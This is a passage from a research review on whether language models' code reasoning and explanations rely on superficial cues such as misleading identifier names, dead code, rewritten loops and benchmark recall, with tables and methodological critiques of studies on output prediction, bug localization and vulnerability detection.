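Neutral names barely lowered the last three models' accuracy, so the rest of the code was enough to identify the right description. Yet when functions were given the donor's names, these models chose the donor's description for more than a fifth of them. This is much stronger evidence of overreliance on names than a drop in accuracy when names are removed.

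Code completion gave a similar result. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 86% of functions correctly with the original names, 89% with neutral names and 57% with donor names. In one example, the existing lines began to compute a list's mean absolute deviation, but the function had the donor name `even_odd_count`. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed it by counting the even and odd numbers and returning the difference.

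The summaries also moved towards the donor function, although on average they stayed closer to the original. False names can therefore distort a model's explanation of code as well as its verdict. Agreement between a summary and a verdict is weak evidence that either came from the code's logic, because the same names may have shaped both.

### Attempts to remove the effect

Shen and colleagues tried to make the models ignore false names when summarizing. In one prompt, they included renamed examples with correct summaries. In another, they warned the model that the names might have been altered and told it to replace them with neutral ones before answering. Both prompts recovered some of the loss, but even at their best, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored lower than they did on neutrally named code. This may be because the false names stay in the prompt after the model has rewritten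 the function, so they can still affect the summary.

The researchers also fine-tuned three small models on code with neutral names and scored each summary by how much of its wording it shared with a human-written one. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, fine-tuning raised the score on donor-named code from 12.3 to 16.0 but lowered the score on original code from 22.2 to 20.7.

The researchers measure success by the remaining gap between donor names and original names, but an intervention is unlikely to close that gap completely, because even a model that ignored false names would lack the useful information in the true ones. Neutral names are a fairer comparison. The three fine-tuned models still scored 2 to 4 points lower with donor names than with neutral ones, so the training reduced the problem without removing it. None of the models had trained on misleading names, which might have worked better.

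### Variables whose type the code settles

Descriptions, summaries and completions depend partly on a programmer's purpose, which names often indicate. Shen and colleagues added a type-inference control to test whether names matter when the code alone determines the answer. The model had to say what type of value a variable held, such as a number, a string or a list. For example, if a program contains `total = []` and later `total.append(x)`, `total` is a list, even though its name suggests a number.

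The study used 317 variables from 217 projects. Each variable's type could be inferred from nearby code. Each variable appeared under its original name, a placeholder, or a real name usually given to variables of a different type. The rest of the program stayed the same.

| Variable's name | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
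| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

No renaming changed performance by a statistically significant amount relative to the original names. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini did better with misleading names than with placeholders, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it relied on names.

This control shows that models often don't follow names that conflict with the code, although the other results alone could suggest that they always do. When a line such as `total = []` is enough to answer the question, the models mostly use it. Names seem to matter more when a model has to combine evidence from many lines, which would also explain why author names affected verdicts more on vulnerabilities that require following a program's state.

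The smaller effect in the control may, however, come partly from the smaller change. The researchers renamed only one variable and kept the function's name, whereas Face/Off replaced a whole set of names with another coherent set. Renaming every local name in the type-inference programs would separate the two explanations. The models in both experiments also date from 2024, so their error rates may not apply to newer ones such as GPT-5.2, whose results on renamed code appear in the next section.

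### Wrong names beside correct comments

A model can also describe the logic correctly and keep a wrong name in the same output. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 scrambled JavaScript and asked for a readable version. One program simulated a network diagram in which points push each other apart. Before scrambling it, Guzmán Lorenzo renamed `repulsion` to `attraction` and `damping`, which slows the points, to `amplification`. The scrambling tool stored these false names in an encoded list, which the model could decode.

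The false names appeared in the reconstructed code in all eight baseline runs, but the model often described the quantities correctly. In one output, it kept the name `attraction` and added a comment calling the value the strength of the repulsion force. Across various conditions, 15 of 17 runs combined at least one false name with a correct description. The exact share is uncertain because Guzmán Lorenzo scored these runs alone and knew which names were false, but the `attraction` example leaves little room for interpretation.

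The model described the mathematics correctly but chose a name that did not match its description. Anyone who strips the comments from the reconstructed code has only the wrong name as a guide to what the code does.

The model's behavior may be innocent. The false names were in the scrambled program, so a model asked to recover that program might reasonably preserve them and add comments as helpful corrections. This explanation is weaker for the runs in which Guzmán Lorenzo asked for checks. One prompt told the model to verify that each name matched the mathematics, and another warned that the stored names might be adversarial. Both false names remained in all 12 runs across four prompts, three of which asked for some kind of check.

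Changing the task had more effect than asking the model to be careful. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for an implementation from scratch, `attraction` appeared in one run out of five and `amplification` in none. The formulas and main parameter values stayed correct in all five. On a second program, which finds the shortest path across a grid, the false names persisted in all five ordinary runs but in none of the five implementations from scratch. So the model could choose correct names, and its understanding of the algorithm influenced the names more when it wasn't translating an existing text.

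Guzmán Lorenzo also tried names with no connection to physics. Opus 4.6 kept `combustion` in place of `repulsion` in all five runs. But when all the terms came from a consistent engineering vocabulary, it replaced them with the correct names in all five runs. The model may recognize a complete set of terms from another field more easily than isolated errors, though one set of engineering terms can't establish this.

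In single exploratory runs, Opus 4.6 corrected false names in readable code. In a later check, a fresh copy of the model received the reconstructed code, which had wrong names and correct comments. It pointed out the mismatch in two of three runs but never fully corrected the names. The experiment covered only two programs and one main model, so it can't establish how common this mismatch is, but it does show that a correct explanation doesn't always determine the rest of an answer.

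### Bad names and human readers

One objection is that people rely on names too. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, 88 Java developers searched short programs for errors. Descriptive names helped them find logic errors about 14% faster but made no difference for syntax errors, which can be found without understanding what the program does. In the type-inference control, the effect of names on models similarly depended on the task.

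Misleading names can also lead experienced programmers to wrong conclusions. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) asked nine professional developers to explain six methods from widely used Java libraries. Some saw the real variable names, while others started with single letters. Real names helped on three methods. On a fourth, two of the four developers who saw them gave the same wrong answer, while everyone who started with single letters answered correctly. The method replaces individual characters, but its parameters, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, have the type String, and the two developers thought it replaced whole strings. In a fifth method, a variable called `targetString` (misspelled in the original) held a number. One developer who saw the real names gave up and another answered wrongly, while the single-letter group made no errors.

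These groups were tiny, but the result suggests that not every mistake caused by a name shows a failure to understand code. Most names in working software are informative, so relying on them is as sensible as relying on comments that are usually true.

Two studies allow a closer comparison, because people and models predicted the outputs of the same 20 short functions. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested 50 computer science undergraduates. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) then tested small models of up to 8 billion parameters.

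| Reader | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

The accuracy of the two models, both trained to reason, fell by 11 to 12 points with misleading names and by about one point or less with neutral ones. The students' average hardly changed, but with misleading names their accuracy fell from 43% to 26% in JavaScript and rose from 38% to 50% in Python. Each of these percentages comes from only about 60 answers to a small set of functions.

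The baseline also weakens the comparison. The researchers had already replaced the function's name with a placeholder in the "original" programs, so neither group saw the real name, which is often the most informative one. Shen and colleagues found that renaming a single function harmed summaries more than renaming a parameter or local variable. The misleading versions had a false function name instead of a placeholder, so they differed from the baseline in more than the quality of their variable names.

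Timing gives a better clue about how readers handled the misleading names. These names were the only kind of edit under which students' correct answers generally took longer than their wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that students who trusted the names answered quickly and wrongly, while those who followed the data took longer. The models showed no such pattern in a larger test with other programs. Under misleading names, their correct chains of thought averaged 962 tokens and their wrong ones 1,014. Correct chains were also about as long as they were under neutral names, with an estimated ratio of 1.01. These lengths give no sign that the models did extra work to overcome a misleading name, although length is a crude measure of effort and people's response times include reading.

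Le, Nguyen and Nguyen found that reasoning models tended to fail on the same tasks as the students, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while the other models' correlations were close to zero. This doesn't show that the reasoning models worked through the code as the students did. On the same long function, a student can fail by losing track of a variable and a model can fail by guessing from the name.

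The comparison with human programmers therefore changes which errors count as reasonable, but it doesn't excuse an inaccurate explanation. A programmer who misreads a function and says "I assumed from the name that it replaces strings" has still honestly explained the mistake. A model's explanation should be just as accurate about what led to its verdict.

### From a changed name to the written reasoning

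Suppose a model answers 4 for the summing function called `compute_max`. If it wrote that the loop keeps the largest value, the name corrupted the reasoning, and the reasoning led to the verdict. If it traced the running total to 7 and then answered 4, the name affected the verdict without changing the written steps. Both errors lower accuracy equally. Most of the renaming results above are accuracy scores, so they show that verdicts depend on names but not whether names act through the written reasoning.

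The counterfactual test from the first section also helps little here, because an explanation of a renamed program almost has to use the inserted names. For example, "`compute_max` returns 4" contains the inserted name but doesn't show whether the name influenced the model. As with comments, only explanations that give the name's meaning as a reason should count, such as "the function is called `compute_max`, so it returns the largest element".

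Measuring the direct and indirect effects from the first section requires swapping chains of thought between two versions of a program. Renaming makes this easy because both versions have the same structure, so a researcher only has to change the names in the reasoning to match. None of the renaming studies above made such a swap.

Even if a model's verdict stays the same under every renaming, its reasoning may still be post-hoc, because renaming rules out only shortcuts that depend on names. The model may have traced the code, or it may have recognized a common algorithm from its structure, recalled what such functions return, and written the steps afterwards.

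## Dead code and equivalent rewrites

Rewriting a program's statements changes its structure, which renaming does not, so it can test whether a model relies on structural shortcuts. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 models on rewritten and renamed versions of CRUXEval programs, and on new inputs to the original programs. Most models lost a few points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 99% of the original questions correctly but lost about 23 points on the rewritten programs and about the same on the renamed ones. Spiess and colleagues conclude that even leading models lack robustness on this task. Their other results suggest that GPT-5.2 may have already known many of the original answers.

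### Four rewrites and a renaming

The four rewrites work like this:

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operand swap | `if xs[i - 1] > xs[i]:` | `if xs[i] < xs[i - 1]:` |
| Block swap | `if a > b: n = 0`, `else: n += 1` | `if not a > b: n += 1`, `else: n = 0` |
| For-while swap | `for i in range(1, len(xs)):` | `i = 1`, then `while i < len(xs):` with `i += 1` at the end of the body |
| Dead code | – | A block that never runs, such as `while False: i = 0` |

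The researchers ran each edited program on its original input to confirm that the output had not changed. Unlike a false comment, these edits don't suggest any particular wrong answer. The dead code resembles CodeCrash's garbage code, but the paper gives one average for all four rewrites, so the effect of dead code alone is unknown.

In the separate renaming edit, Spiess and colleagues replaced every identifier with one taken from 50 large Python projects, choosing common names more often. The new names are familiar but unrelated to the program, like the borrowed names in the previous section.

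The accuracy of five of the models was:

| Model | Original | Renamed | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | 75.75% | 76.40% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20% | 93.88% | 87.92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 98.37% | 95.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 66.13% | 61.25% | 61.66% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.63% | 66.13% | 57.87% |

The rewrites and the renaming each lowered the accuracy of the 11 open-weight models by an average of 3 points. Roughly 23% of GPT-5.2's verdicts went from right to wrong. Its fall in accuracy is close to its flip rate because it had almost no wrong answers that could flip to right.

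GPT-5.2's loss from renaming is surprisingly large, given that placeholder names lowered the CRUXEval scores of the older models in CodeCrash by only 2.4 points when they answered directly. Unrelated names may do more harm than placeholders, but they hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro.

### Ten new inputs for each program

Spiess and colleagues also changed the inputs while keeping the programs the same. They altered each original input according to its type, ran the program to get the new output, and repeated this until they had ten new inputs. They could do this for 684 programs, on which GPT-5.2 scored 99.12% with the original inputs and 79.61% with the new ones.

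Spiess and colleagues then introduced a stricter measure, the percentage of programs for which the model predicts the right output for all ten new inputs. GPT-5.2 scored 56%, GPT-5 Nano 83% and Gemini 3 Pro 97%. They argue that this measures understanding better than ordinary accuracy, because a model that understands a program should get every input right.

The strict score is hard to compare with the 99%, since it requires ten correct answers per program instead of one. If GPT-5.2's errors had fallen at random across the new questions, it would have got all ten right on only about 10% of programs (0.796 to the tenth power). It did so on 56%, so its errors were concentrated in the other 44%, where it still answered slightly more than half of the questions correctly.

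### Known questions under a known prompt

New inputs can be harder than the originals. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) gave models the same Python programs with inputs that took longer to run. Of 2,397 pairs of answers, 528 went from right to wrong and 147 from wrong to right. But harder inputs can't explain GPT-5.2's loss of accuracy in the CRUXEval experiment, because GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro each did as well on the new inputs as on the old ones.

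A change of prompt gives a better clue. Spiess and colleagues had started with CRUXEval's published prompt, including its worked examples. They later wrote a version that told the model to analyse the type and value of every variable and to name the error if the program would crash. They tried this version on the same ordinary questions, none of which involves a crash:

| Input | Prompt | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
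|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 99.12% | 96.78% | 99.10% |
| New | Original | 79.61% | 96.61% | 99.36% |
| Original | Changed | 76.17% | 97.08% | 99.42% |
| New | Changed | 75.98% | 96.87% | 99.33% |

The changed prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score by 23 points on the original inputs but by less than 4 on the new ones, so the gap between the two shrank from 19.5 points to 0.2. GPT-5.2 therefore scored 99% only when the program, input and prompt all matched the published benchmark, and between 75% and 80% when any of them changed.

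This pattern fits much better with recall than with a poor understanding of code, because the program and input in the third row are the same as in the first and so are no harder to trace. On the recall explanation, GPT-5.2 had learned the answers to the published questions, and the published prompt helped it retrieve them. It could have learned them, since CRUXEval came out in 2024 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* model page gives a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025.

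Earlier evidence supports this. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) altered problems from CRUXEval and other benchmarks and ran the altered code to get new answers. Models from the GPT, Llama and Phi families scored lower on the altered problems. The researchers took this as a sign that the models relied partly on recall. But some of the edits also added steps to the problem, so part of the drop may come from extra difficulty. The changed prompt in the GPT-5.2 comparison adds no steps to the program.

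The recall explanation has a weak point. The changed prompt still contains the original program and input, so we might expect a model that had memorized the answer to recognize the question anyway. For recall to explain the result, it would have to depend on the surrounding text as well. This is plausible because language models learn to continue particular sequences of text, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

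The changed prompt may also have introduced new mistakes. Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 now wrongly predicted an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly. Unless these mistakes clustered on the original inputs, they explain only a few of the 23 points lost on those inputs. Alternatively, the researchers may have accidentally run the original questions at a different setting from the rest. That would produce the same pattern, though nothing in the paper suggests it happened.

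Spiess and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5, and that compression may have made it less prone to overfitting. Counting how often GPT-5.2 gives the old output for a new input, as Le and colleagues did for other models, would test recall directly. So would withholding the input and checking whether GPT-5.2 still gives the published output.

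### Answers without reasoning

The default settings may explain why GPT-5.2 did worse than a smaller and older model. Spiess and colleagues used them for all three commercial models because developers often leave them unchanged. Users can choose how much GPT-5.2 reasons before answering, and the default is "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. The guide recommends asking the model to outline its steps at this setting, but CRUXEval's prompt includes the instruction "Do NOT output any extra information".

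If the documented default applied, GPT-5.2 had to answer without writing any hidden or visible reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro defaults to a high level of reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. GPT-5 Nano probably reasoned too, because, according to OpenAI's guide, it rejects certain parameters that GPT-5.2 accepts only with reasoning turned off. In that case, the comparison is between one model that answered immediately and two that could reason through the program first.

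Reasoning makes a large difference on this kind of task. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 74.8% of questions correctly at high reasoning effort and 25.2% at minimal effort. The programs were longer than CRUXEval's, and half the questions asked for the values of variables partway through the run. But even on questions about the final output for the shorter inputs, the model scored 93.0% at high effort and 46.2% at minimal effort.

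GPT-5.2's score of 76% to 80% is respectable, and well above GPT-4's 63% for direct answers. The 99% is surprising, because a model that gets a fifth of similar questions wrong when it answers immediately probably didn't reach 99% by calculating every published answer.

GPT-5, which does reason, performed no worse after the combined structural edit in TREAT. GPT-5.2 might do equally well with reasoning turned on, but Spiess and colleagues did not test this.

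Their results on crashing programs also show how much the instructions matter. The researchers put the new inputs that caused errors into a separate set. Under the original prompt, which asks for an output value without mentioning errors, GPT-5.2 named the right error only 15% of the time. When they added a warning that a program might crash, with an example, its score rose to 81%, about the same as on ordinary new inputs. GPT-5.2 could evidently identify most of these errors but did not report them until the prompt allowed for them.

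The models' tracing is still unreliable. Across all 14 models, accuracy fell from 59% on runs with at most one decision, such as a loop check or an `if` condition, to 34% on runs with more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception and did slightly better on runs with more decisions. The programs with long runs probably differ in other ways too, but we would expect this general trend if most models tried to follow the code and sometimes lost track.

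The experiment can't show whether explanations were faithful, because Spiess and colleagues did not collect any for analysis. Some models added an explanation after the answer despite the instructions, but the researchers scored only the outputs. Comparing GPT-5.2's traces for original and new inputs would help distinguish tracing from recall. A model that makes mistakes when tracing new inputs should make similar mistakes on the original ones. If its answers to the original inputs were all correct despite faulty traces, that would suggest it had recalled them.

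### Bugs that models found once and then missed

A newly planted bug is harder for a model to find from memory. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) planted single-line bugs in 637 Python and 670 Java programs. They changed a loop's range by one, added an early return, or swapped a logical or arithmetic operator. Ten models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, received each program with a description of what it should do and had to name the faulty line. The researchers dropped any bug that none of the models found.

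When a model found a bug in a program, the researchers edited the program without changing its behaviour and asked the same model again, with no record of its earlier answer. They added dead code, replaced comments with misleading ones, gave variables misleading names, or, in Java only, changed the order of the functions. They also tested combinations of these edits. The model under test wrote the dead code and the misleading comments and names, and software inserted them while tracking where the faulty line moved.

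Across more than 750,000 tasks, the models missed 78% of the bugs they had previously found. The average share that they found again after each edit was:

| Edit | Bugs found again |
|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 29.0% |
| Misleading comments | 25.6% |
| Dead code | 20.4% |
| Reordered functions (Java only) | About 17% |

Models found fewer of the bugs again when a program had more edits. The share fell from 42.9% with one edit to 29.3% with eight edits of the same kind in Python, and from 15.8% to 8.6% in Java.

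In one example, dead code drew a model's attention directly. The program simulated a car, and the bug was an incorrect adjustment to the car's vertical position. After the researchers added an unreachable function for debugging sensor values, the model blamed a logging call inside that function.

Another example is less convincing because the line Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified after the code was changed also looks like a real bug. Claude first found a loop that stopped one row early in a program for placing queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. The researchers then renamed the main function to `howManyQueens` and `board` to `final_result`, and added a false comment. Claude now identified `result.append(list())` as the bug. As printed in the paper, that line adds an empty list where a finished arrangement should go.

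The 78% is also a poor estimate of how much harm the edits did, because Haroon and colleagues do not report asking the models about the same unedited programs a second time. Before the edits, GPT-4o found 20% to 33% of the bugs in the Python programs, depending on the type of bug, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet found 32% to 59%. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of finding each of 100 bugs on any attempt. It finds about 30 the first time. If it is asked about those 30 again, with nothing changed, it finds about 9 and misses 70%. Real models are more consistent than this, since some bugs are easier than others, but retesting only the bugs a model found the first time guarantees some loss.

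A bug's position in the program may explain some of the rest. The programs averaged 250 lines, and 56% of the bugs that models found were in the first quarter of the program, compared with 6% in the last. Reordering functions can move a bug to a place where models rarely find one, even though it adds no misleading text. Haroon and colleagues don't say whether they showed the models line numbers. If the models had to count lines themselves, added code would make them more likely to give the wrong number for the right line.

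Comparing the edits with each other avoids part of this problem, because they all start from bugs that the model had found once. The 13.5-point fall in Python from one edit to eight is therefore better evidence of harm than the 78%, although the added text also makes the programs longer. Comparisons between models are less certain, because each model wrote its own distractions and some models may have written more convincing ones.

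### Current models on transformed programs

Haroon and colleagues found improvements of only 1% to 2% between successive versions of Claude and Gemini. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (October 2026) reports very different results for newer models. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues planted 610 single-line bugs in 144 Python solutions to problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They then transformed each faulty program in up to five ways, producing 3,022 new versions.

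They checked these versions more thoroughly than most studies do. The transformed version of the correct program had to pass all of its tests, and the transformed faulty program had to fail at exactly the same point as before. Undoing the planted change also had to make every test pass. The models then read a description of the problem and the numbered lines of the program, reasoned, and submitted one line with an explanation. The table shows how often they found the bug without running any code:

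| Model | Before transformation | After transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Sol 6.1 (OpenAI) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Luna 6 (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 96.7% |

One kind of transformation added dead code, conditions that are always true, and generic comments such as "WARNING: do not modify", which made a typical program five times as long. Another replaced all variable names with single letters. Neither changed any model's accuracy by more than one point.

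Rewriting loops and conditions did more harm. One transformation turned `for` loops into a more explicit form and wrapped conditions in two negations, so that `a > b` might become `not (not a > b)`. It lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for Luna 6 and 2.4 for Qwen 3.8. A mixture of many edits, including these, lowered their accuracy by 3.8 and 2.1 points, respectively. Sol 6.1 was unaffected overall.

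Daxerer and colleagues then looked at which lines the models wrongly flagged, counting only errors on bugs that the same model had found in both of its attempts on the original program. About 70% of these new errors flagged a condition with a double negation, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. Two negations cancel out, so a model that worked through the condition should have ruled it out. Still, there was some reason to suspect these conditions, because the prompt stated that the program contained one planted bug, some of the real bugs were an added or missing negation, and few programmers would write `not (not a > b)` on purpose. When the researchers encouraged the models to run the program, the accuracy gap between original and transformed programs almost disappeared.

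Requiring two earlier successes also makes the comparison with the 78% fairer. On the two most damaging transformations, Luna 6 missed only about 4% of the bugs it had found twice before. Selecting bugs by past success distorts the results little when a model finds nearly all of them.

The studies differ in program size as well as in the age of their models. LeetCode programs with planted bugs typically had 12 to 14 lines before transformation, compared with an average of 250 in Haroon and colleagues' study. The newer results therefore don't show that Sol 6.1 would ignore dead code in a large program. The results also depend on grading. Some transformations split the faulty statement across several lines, and Daxerer and colleagues accepted any of those lines as correct. Had they accepted only the exact line with the planted change, Luna 6's overall loss would have been 8.8 points instead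 of 1.5.

The models may also have recognized the problems, as Daxerer and colleagues acknowledge. LeetCode solutions are widely available, and the problem description stayed the same after each transformation. A model could find a bug by remembering a standard solution and looking for the line that differs from it. This is a reasonable method, but it requires less tracing than readers might infer from the scores.

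They also recommend checking whether errors on rewritten code cluster on a particular construct, as the errors in their study did on double negations, before blaming unfamiliarity for a fall in accuracy. Nobody has done this for GPT-5.2's CRUXEval errors. But its scores fell by similar amounts after rewriting, renaming and a change of prompt, which have no construct in common, so recall remains the better explanation for GPT-5.2's lower scores.

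Daxerer and colleagues checked the explanations in 195 answers they had graded as correct and, with help from a language model, found that 192 identified the planted bug. This is good evidence that the explanations were correct, but as Jacovi and Goldberg's rules imply, it doesn't show that they were faithful. The check also left out the wrong answers, which would be more revealing. If a model blames `not (not a > b)` and writes that it reverses the comparison, the model has misread the code, and its explanation may describe that mistake accurately. If it gives some other reason why the condition is wrong, it may have chosen the line because it looked odd and found the argument afterwards.

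## Explanations graded before and after a program is rewritten

When a vulnerability has a public record and a patch, researchers know its cause and can grade a model's explanation as well as its verdict. A model that calls a function vulnerable for the wrong reason gets no credit. These grades measure whether an explanation is correct, not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its verdict, but comparing them before and after a rewrite can give some evidence of whether the two are linked. Suppose an edit leaves the flaw in place, and the model keeps its verdict but now blames something else. The new explanation may faithfully reflect a new mistake in the model's reasoning, or the verdict may never have depended on the cause the model gave.

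### Right verdicts with the wrong cause

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, graded models' explanations for 114 real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects and for the patched code. (The first section refers to this paper by its later title, *Beyond True or False*.) Ten models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each function with its callers, the functions it calls and the relevant type definitions. One prompt asked whether the code was vulnerable and why. The other asked whether it contained a named type of vulnerability.

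Grading requires a reference account of each flaw. GPT-5 wrote these accounts from the public vulnerability entry, the patch and the developers' discussions, and rated its confidence in each account. Two of the researchers reviewed those with low ratings or conflicting sources. GPT-5 then compared every model's explanation with the reference and marked it as a match or a mismatch.

In the February 2026 version of the paper, 36.4% of correct verdicts came with a wrong cause. In the later version, the share is 30.3% (725 of 2,394).

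GPT-5 wrote most of the references and also did the grading, so if it misread a patch, it would mark down a model that had read the patch correctly. For the February version, two researchers checked 200 of the mismatches and overturned six, an error rate of 3%. They didn't check any matches, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-5 accepted a flawed explanation. The later version gives error rates of 9% and 1.5%. Even if GPT-5 had wrongly failed explanations in 9% of all 2,394 cases, more than a fifth of the correct verdicts would still be paired with a wrong cause.

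The true share for verdicts of "vulnerable" is probably higher than 30.3%. The 114 vulnerable functions, ten models and two prompts allow at most 2,280 correct verdicts of "vulnerable", so the 2,394 apparently include some correct verdicts of "safe", which need no matching reason under the paper's scoring rules.

Luck accounts for many of these cases. If every model judged both versions of every function under both prompts, the models gave 4,560 answers, and the 2,394 correct ones make up about 53%. A model that flags code nearly at random will be right about half the time on such pairs, and it has to name some cause whenever it flags something. The wrong causes are therefore good evidence that many correct verdicts did not come from finding the flaw. They don't show what produced those verdicts, and a model that names a wrong cause can still be faithfully reporting how it misread the code.

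Lu and colleagues sorted 200 failed explanations by hand into 12 kinds of error, and GPT-5 then labelled the rest. Most errors were misreadings of the code or faulty inferences from it, such as losing track of where a value goes or ignoring a check that makes the code safe. One category, "spurious causality", covers explanations that wrongly attribute the flaw to a superficial feature of the code. Even this label doesn't show whether that feature caused the model's verdict.

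### How the reasoning score works

To combine both grades, Lu and colleagues count a vulnerable function as a true positive (*TP*) only if the model flags it and gives a matching cause. Flagging it for a wrong cause counts as a false negative (*FN*), just like calling it safe. A safe function that the model flags is normally a false positive (*FP*), but it counts as correct if the explanation matches the reference, for example because it describes how the patch works. The main score is

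*F1* = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

On the real vulnerabilities, Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 scored above 60% when only the verdict counted and below 50% when the cause had to match too. Llama 3.1 8B fell below 10%. The verdict-only scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that flagged every function in a balanced set of vulnerable and patched versions would score 67%.

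Under a stricter measure, a model had to be right about both versions of a function, naming the cause of the vulnerability in the original and recognizing that the patch had removed it. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 managed this on fewer than 30% of pairs.

### Rewriting around a planted flaw

For the rewriting experiment, Lu and colleagues used the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small C and C++ programs with planted flaws. They chose 100 samples covering five types of flaw, including use-after-free (using memory the program has already released) and integer overflow. They marked the lines responsible for each flaw and edited only the code around them. They used 26 kinds of edit, including renaming, adding functions that nothing calls, splitting loops and rewriting arithmetic in a roundabout way.

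One of the programs allocates an array of 100 numbers, fills it, releases it and then prints its first element. Shortened, it looks like this:

```cpp
data = new long[100];
// a loop sets each element to 5
delete[] data;
printLongLine(data[0]);
```

The rewritten version has the same flaw:

```cpp
data_block = new long[math_func1(100, 4, 4)];
// three loops fill the array
delete[] data_block;
printLongLine(data_block[0]);
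```

The new function `math_func1` adds its first two arguments and subtracts the third, so the array still has 100 elements. Most models identified the use-after-free in the original. Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged the rewritten version vulnerable but gave the wrong cause, warning of a buffer overflow because `math_func1` might return a very large or negative number. DeepSeek-V3 got the verdict wrong, finding no obvious vulnerability and saying that the program released its memory properly. Both answers count equally as false negatives in the reasoning score.

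Averaged over the ten models, the reasoning score fell as follows:

| Prompt | Original programs | Rewritten programs | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No type of flaw named | 53.5% | 26.8% | 26.7 |
| Type of flaw named | 62.0% | 47.5% | 14.5 |

The average score halved with the general prompt. Lu and colleagues suggest that naming the type of flaw focuses a model on the relevant features and keeps the clutter from distracting it. Naming the flaw also gives the model part of the explanation, so it has little left to identify when the prompt asks about use-after-free and the program releases only one array.

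### Were the two sets comparable?

A fair comparison requires original and rewritten programs that differ only in the edits. Juliet programs contain comments such as "FLAW" beside the planted error, and Lu and colleagues removed these comments and some revealing print statements when rewriting the programs. They don't say whether they also removed them from the originals. If they didn't, part of the fall comes from losing these hints rather than from the edits. The one original they print has no such comments and a neutral function name, `func1`, which suggests that they cleaned it too, but one program isn't enough to show whether they cleaned the rest.

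The two sets also differ slightly in size. The published percentages are consistent with 50 vulnerable and 50 safe programs before rewriting, but at least 52 of each afterwards. The few extra programs can't explain why the score halved, but they do mean that the rewritten programs can't all be paired one-to-one with originals.

The equivalence check was weaker than in the output-prediction studies, which ran the edited programs. Each rewritten program had to compile, and then three language models voted on whether it behaved like the original. The printed example contains an error that this kind of check can miss. The original program stores 5 in every element, but the rewritten one stores `math_func3(5L, 6)`, which adds its arguments and gives 11. The programs are therefore not strictly equivalent, although the use-after-free is unaffected and the correct verdict and cause stay the same.

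### Changed verdicts or changed explanations

The reasoning score can't show how many verdicts changed, how many explanations changed while the verdict stayed the same, or how often both changed. Lu and colleagues also report only one score per condition and no rerun of the original programs, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

The percentages do allow a partial reconstruction. The counts below, for the prompt that names no type of flaw, follow from the published precision and recall:

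| Model | Right cause named, original | Right cause named, rewritten | Safe programs flagged, original | Safe programs flagged, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 41 | 31 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 | 24 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | 12 | 22 | 41 |
| Grok-4 | 37 | 13 | 20 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 6 | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26 | 6 | 27 | 43 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22 | 14 | 38 | 50 |

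After the rewrite, the last five models named far fewer true causes but flagged more safe programs as vulnerable. The unused functions and odd arithmetic probably made programs look suspicious whether or not they were vulnerable, so the models still flagged many vulnerable programs but gave the wrong cause, as Llama did. If the edits had mainly hidden the flaws, these models would probably have called more programs safe. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 also named fewer true causes, but they didn't flag many more safe programs, so they may more often have missed the flaw altogether.

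This evidence about the vulnerable programs is indirect, because it comes from the safe ones. The count of flagged safe programs also leaves out those whose explanations matched the reference. Lu and colleagues must already have both the verdicts and the causes, and reporting them in separate columns would settle the matter.

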